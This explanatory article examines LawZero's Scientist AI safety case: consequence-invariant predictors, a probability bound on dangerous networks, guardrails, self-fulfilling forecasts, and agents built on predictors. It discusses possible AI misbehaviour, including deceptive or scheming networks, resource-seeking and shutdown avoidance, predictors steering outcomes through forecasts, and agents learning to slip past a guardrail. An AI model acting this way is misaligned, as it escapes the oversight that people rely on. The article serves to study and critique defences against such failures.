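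The formal definition uses symmetry. Suppose a counter moves left or right along a number line, and published forecasts influence which way it moves. If the predictor gives "right" a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, that becomes the true probability. Every such forecast is accurate, so a reward for accuracy would not stop the predictor from steering the counter. The predictor could bring it to +5 by favouring "right" below 5 and "left" above 5.

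Nothing in the evidence distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it gives "right" a probability of 0.75 at +3, it must give "left" a probability of 0.75 at −3, which pushes the counter away from +5. It therefore can't steer the counter towards +5 from every position. It could still steer it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

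LawZero's safety case proves that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. The data lie in the past, so exchanging equally probable futures doesn't change the result of Bayes' rule. A partly trained network will usually lack this symmetry, so LawZero instead requires the training process to treat a network and its mirror image, in which those futures are exchanged, alike. Its researchers acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to tell from the network's behaviour whether training met this requirement. They also haven't fully worked out how the formal symmetry relates to the practical ban on rewarding consequences.

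### What the main theorem bounds

Training that never rewards steering might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. LawZero calls a predictor dangerous if, over a whole deployment, its answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them.

To bound the chance of this, LawZero sorts networks into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem is

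P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, this limit is one in a million. The hard part is showing that R and C are small, and LawZero's researchers say that nobody can compute either directly.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, Scientist AI acts as a guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The harm is severe damage to 100 users, each of whom receives 100 dangerous replies that the guardrail wrongly allows. If each of these 10,000 mistakes occurred in 1% of the networks in a band, independently of the others, the share of networks making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

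They also prove a limit for an idealised case in which a network's errors point in a random direction in a high-dimensional space. If the space has 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter for the harm, then on average 1% of the squared error lies in those 100. By their formula, the chance that 10% or more lies there is below 10^−313.

But a real network's mistakes are rarely independent. A network that hadn't learned to recognise slow manipulation could allow all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the share of such networks might be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. The simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues found makes this more worrying, because a general failure to notice manipulation is simpler than 10,000 unrelated errors.

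LawZero's researchers call the chatbot figure illustrative and accept that the argument from rarity could fail if harmful errors were common among networks with the same loss. Their design also requires training to include enough questions about harm, which should penalise such a blind spot. This is sensible, but the engineers would have to think of the relevant questions.

The argument for a small C is that training receives no signal about which networks are dangerous, so it can't favour them for being dangerous. But they might still happen to be easier for gradient descent to reach.

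Engineers could test a claimed value of R by collecting many networks with similar losses and trying to provoke harmful behaviour in them. Finding several dangerous networks would refute a claim that R is very small, but finding none would not confirm it, because engineers could not sample enough networks to detect a share like one in a billion.

### What LawZero proves, assumes and leaves out

The table separates the main steps.

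| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The system's possible causal models include a correct one | Assumed |
| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the queries it will receive | Assumed |
| A predictor that gets this close is rarely confident where the posterior is not | Proved |
| A guardrail based on the exact posterior keeps the total risk of a deployment low | Assumed |
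| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued informally, with a proof for idealised errors |
| Training does not make dangerous predictors much more common | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved from the definition of R and the assumed limit C |

The assumption about the guardrail needs separate evidence because small risks can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the odds of harm by 1%, and the effects multiply, the odds rise by a factor of about 21,000, even though no single answer would come close to a threshold of 0.5.

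LawZero also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain too little about a hazard, the exact posterior may underestimate it, and a predictor that misses the hazard could still count as safe.

The safety case does not cover honest mistakes of this kind, whether they come from too little data or too little computation. It also does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, queries worded to trick it, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on top of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

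### Could it develop goals anyway?

There seems to be little published criticism of the 2026 safety case so far, so most objections come from earlier debates or from LawZero's own discussion. A common objection is that any sufficiently capable system will seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any task, including prediction.

LawZero replies that training scores the predictor only on fixed data, so a network that tried to acquire more computers would not get a better score for it. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. This removes an important reason to expect hidden goals, but it is less reassuring about the deceptive networks that Hubinger described. LawZero's answer to those relies on such networks being rare, which depends on the unknown values of R and C.

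The posterior itself might also favour a hypothesis in which a hidden schemer influenced the data. LawZero expects the explainer to reveal such a hypothesis, and the guardrail to become more cautious because the hypothesis predicts harm. This answer is reasonable for a schemer within the world the system describes. It works less well for the manipulators in Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior, who choose the forecast itself and could forecast that no harm will follow.

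*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique of the earlier design, predicts that the system would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 design addresses part of this objection, because the system can predict its own published answers.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose voters trust the system so much that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if their published forecast is at least 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would then both be accurate, so the system could largely decide the election by choosing which one to publish.

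For each possible forecast, LawZero would have the predictor estimate how likely the candidate would be to win if the system published it. Each question has one answer, and training never rewards the predictor for choosing which forecast to publish. Ordinary code outside the network would make that choice, using rules people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less expected harm. If voters instead reacted against the forecast, no forecast would be accurate, and the code could publish the one with the smallest error or withhold the answer.

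This stops the network from making the choice in secret, but the published forecast still influences the election, and somebody has to write the rule. The predictor must also answer questions about forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to answer such questions accurately is an open problem.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor could ask how likely each of many actions is to achieve a goal, and then take the one most likely to work. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest limiting the public to factual questions and banning questions about how agents would behave. This would block questions about what an expert chemist would do to make a drug, but also many harmless questions about what people are likely to do.

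In the interview, Bengio accepts that the predictor can become an agent and says LawZero plans to build one. Companies want agents, and a version that serves only as a guardrail, checking other systems' actions, would be a first step. Bengio warns that a separately trained agent could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly allows. LawZero would therefore train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and discourage the agent from choosing actions for which the guardrail's risk estimate is uncertain.

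That should help with mistakes the guardrail can recognise as uncertain, but it gives less protection against confident mistakes, which a search over many actions also tends to find. Bengio says similar mathematics can support guarantees for the agent, but LawZero's published safety case currently makes a formal argument only for a predictor that people consult. LawZero's plans also include the agent, which would be more useful but would need a new argument.

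### Does the language mean what people mean?

The predictor might interpret "the diamond is safe" as "a well-informed person would say the diamond is safe". It would then be what Christiano and colleagues called a human simulator, rather than a direct translator. Marking a statement as factual doesn't by itself ensure that the network interprets it as a fact about the world.

LawZero's main reply is that the same words recur in measurements, paraphrases, contradictions and claims by many sources. A single fact, such as a compound's effect on the body, can explain both laboratory readings and the statements of doctors and patients. A strange interpretation would need a longer description to explain all of these, and the posterior gives shorter explanations more probability. If several meanings remain plausible, the predictor should spread its probability over them, which makes the guardrail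 more cautious.

This reply is strongest where people have direct measurements. It is weaker for questions about motives or values, where nearly all the evidence is what people claim, and a good model of what people would say could explain most of it. LawZero treats its account of meaning as an assumption to test. Researchers could, for example, check whether the predictor distinguishes "S said that X" from "X", and whether its answers stay the same when translated. These tests would catch simple errors, but a predictor that consistently simulates what people would say could pass many of them.

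The explainer adds some protection, because its statements have to contribute to accurate predictions. But LawZero accepts that the network could have beliefs that it never expresses in language, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved.

### From theory to a trained system

LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. For its first experiments, it could train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, or fine-tune existing ones. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but Bengio says the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, since an existing model may already have learned goals from imitation and rewards. He hopes early experiments will show less deception without a loss of capability, and so persuade companies or governments to pay for a larger system.

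BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments will fund more researchers and computing. The C$300 million is probably enough for a substantial test, though small compared with the budgets of the leading AI companies. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.
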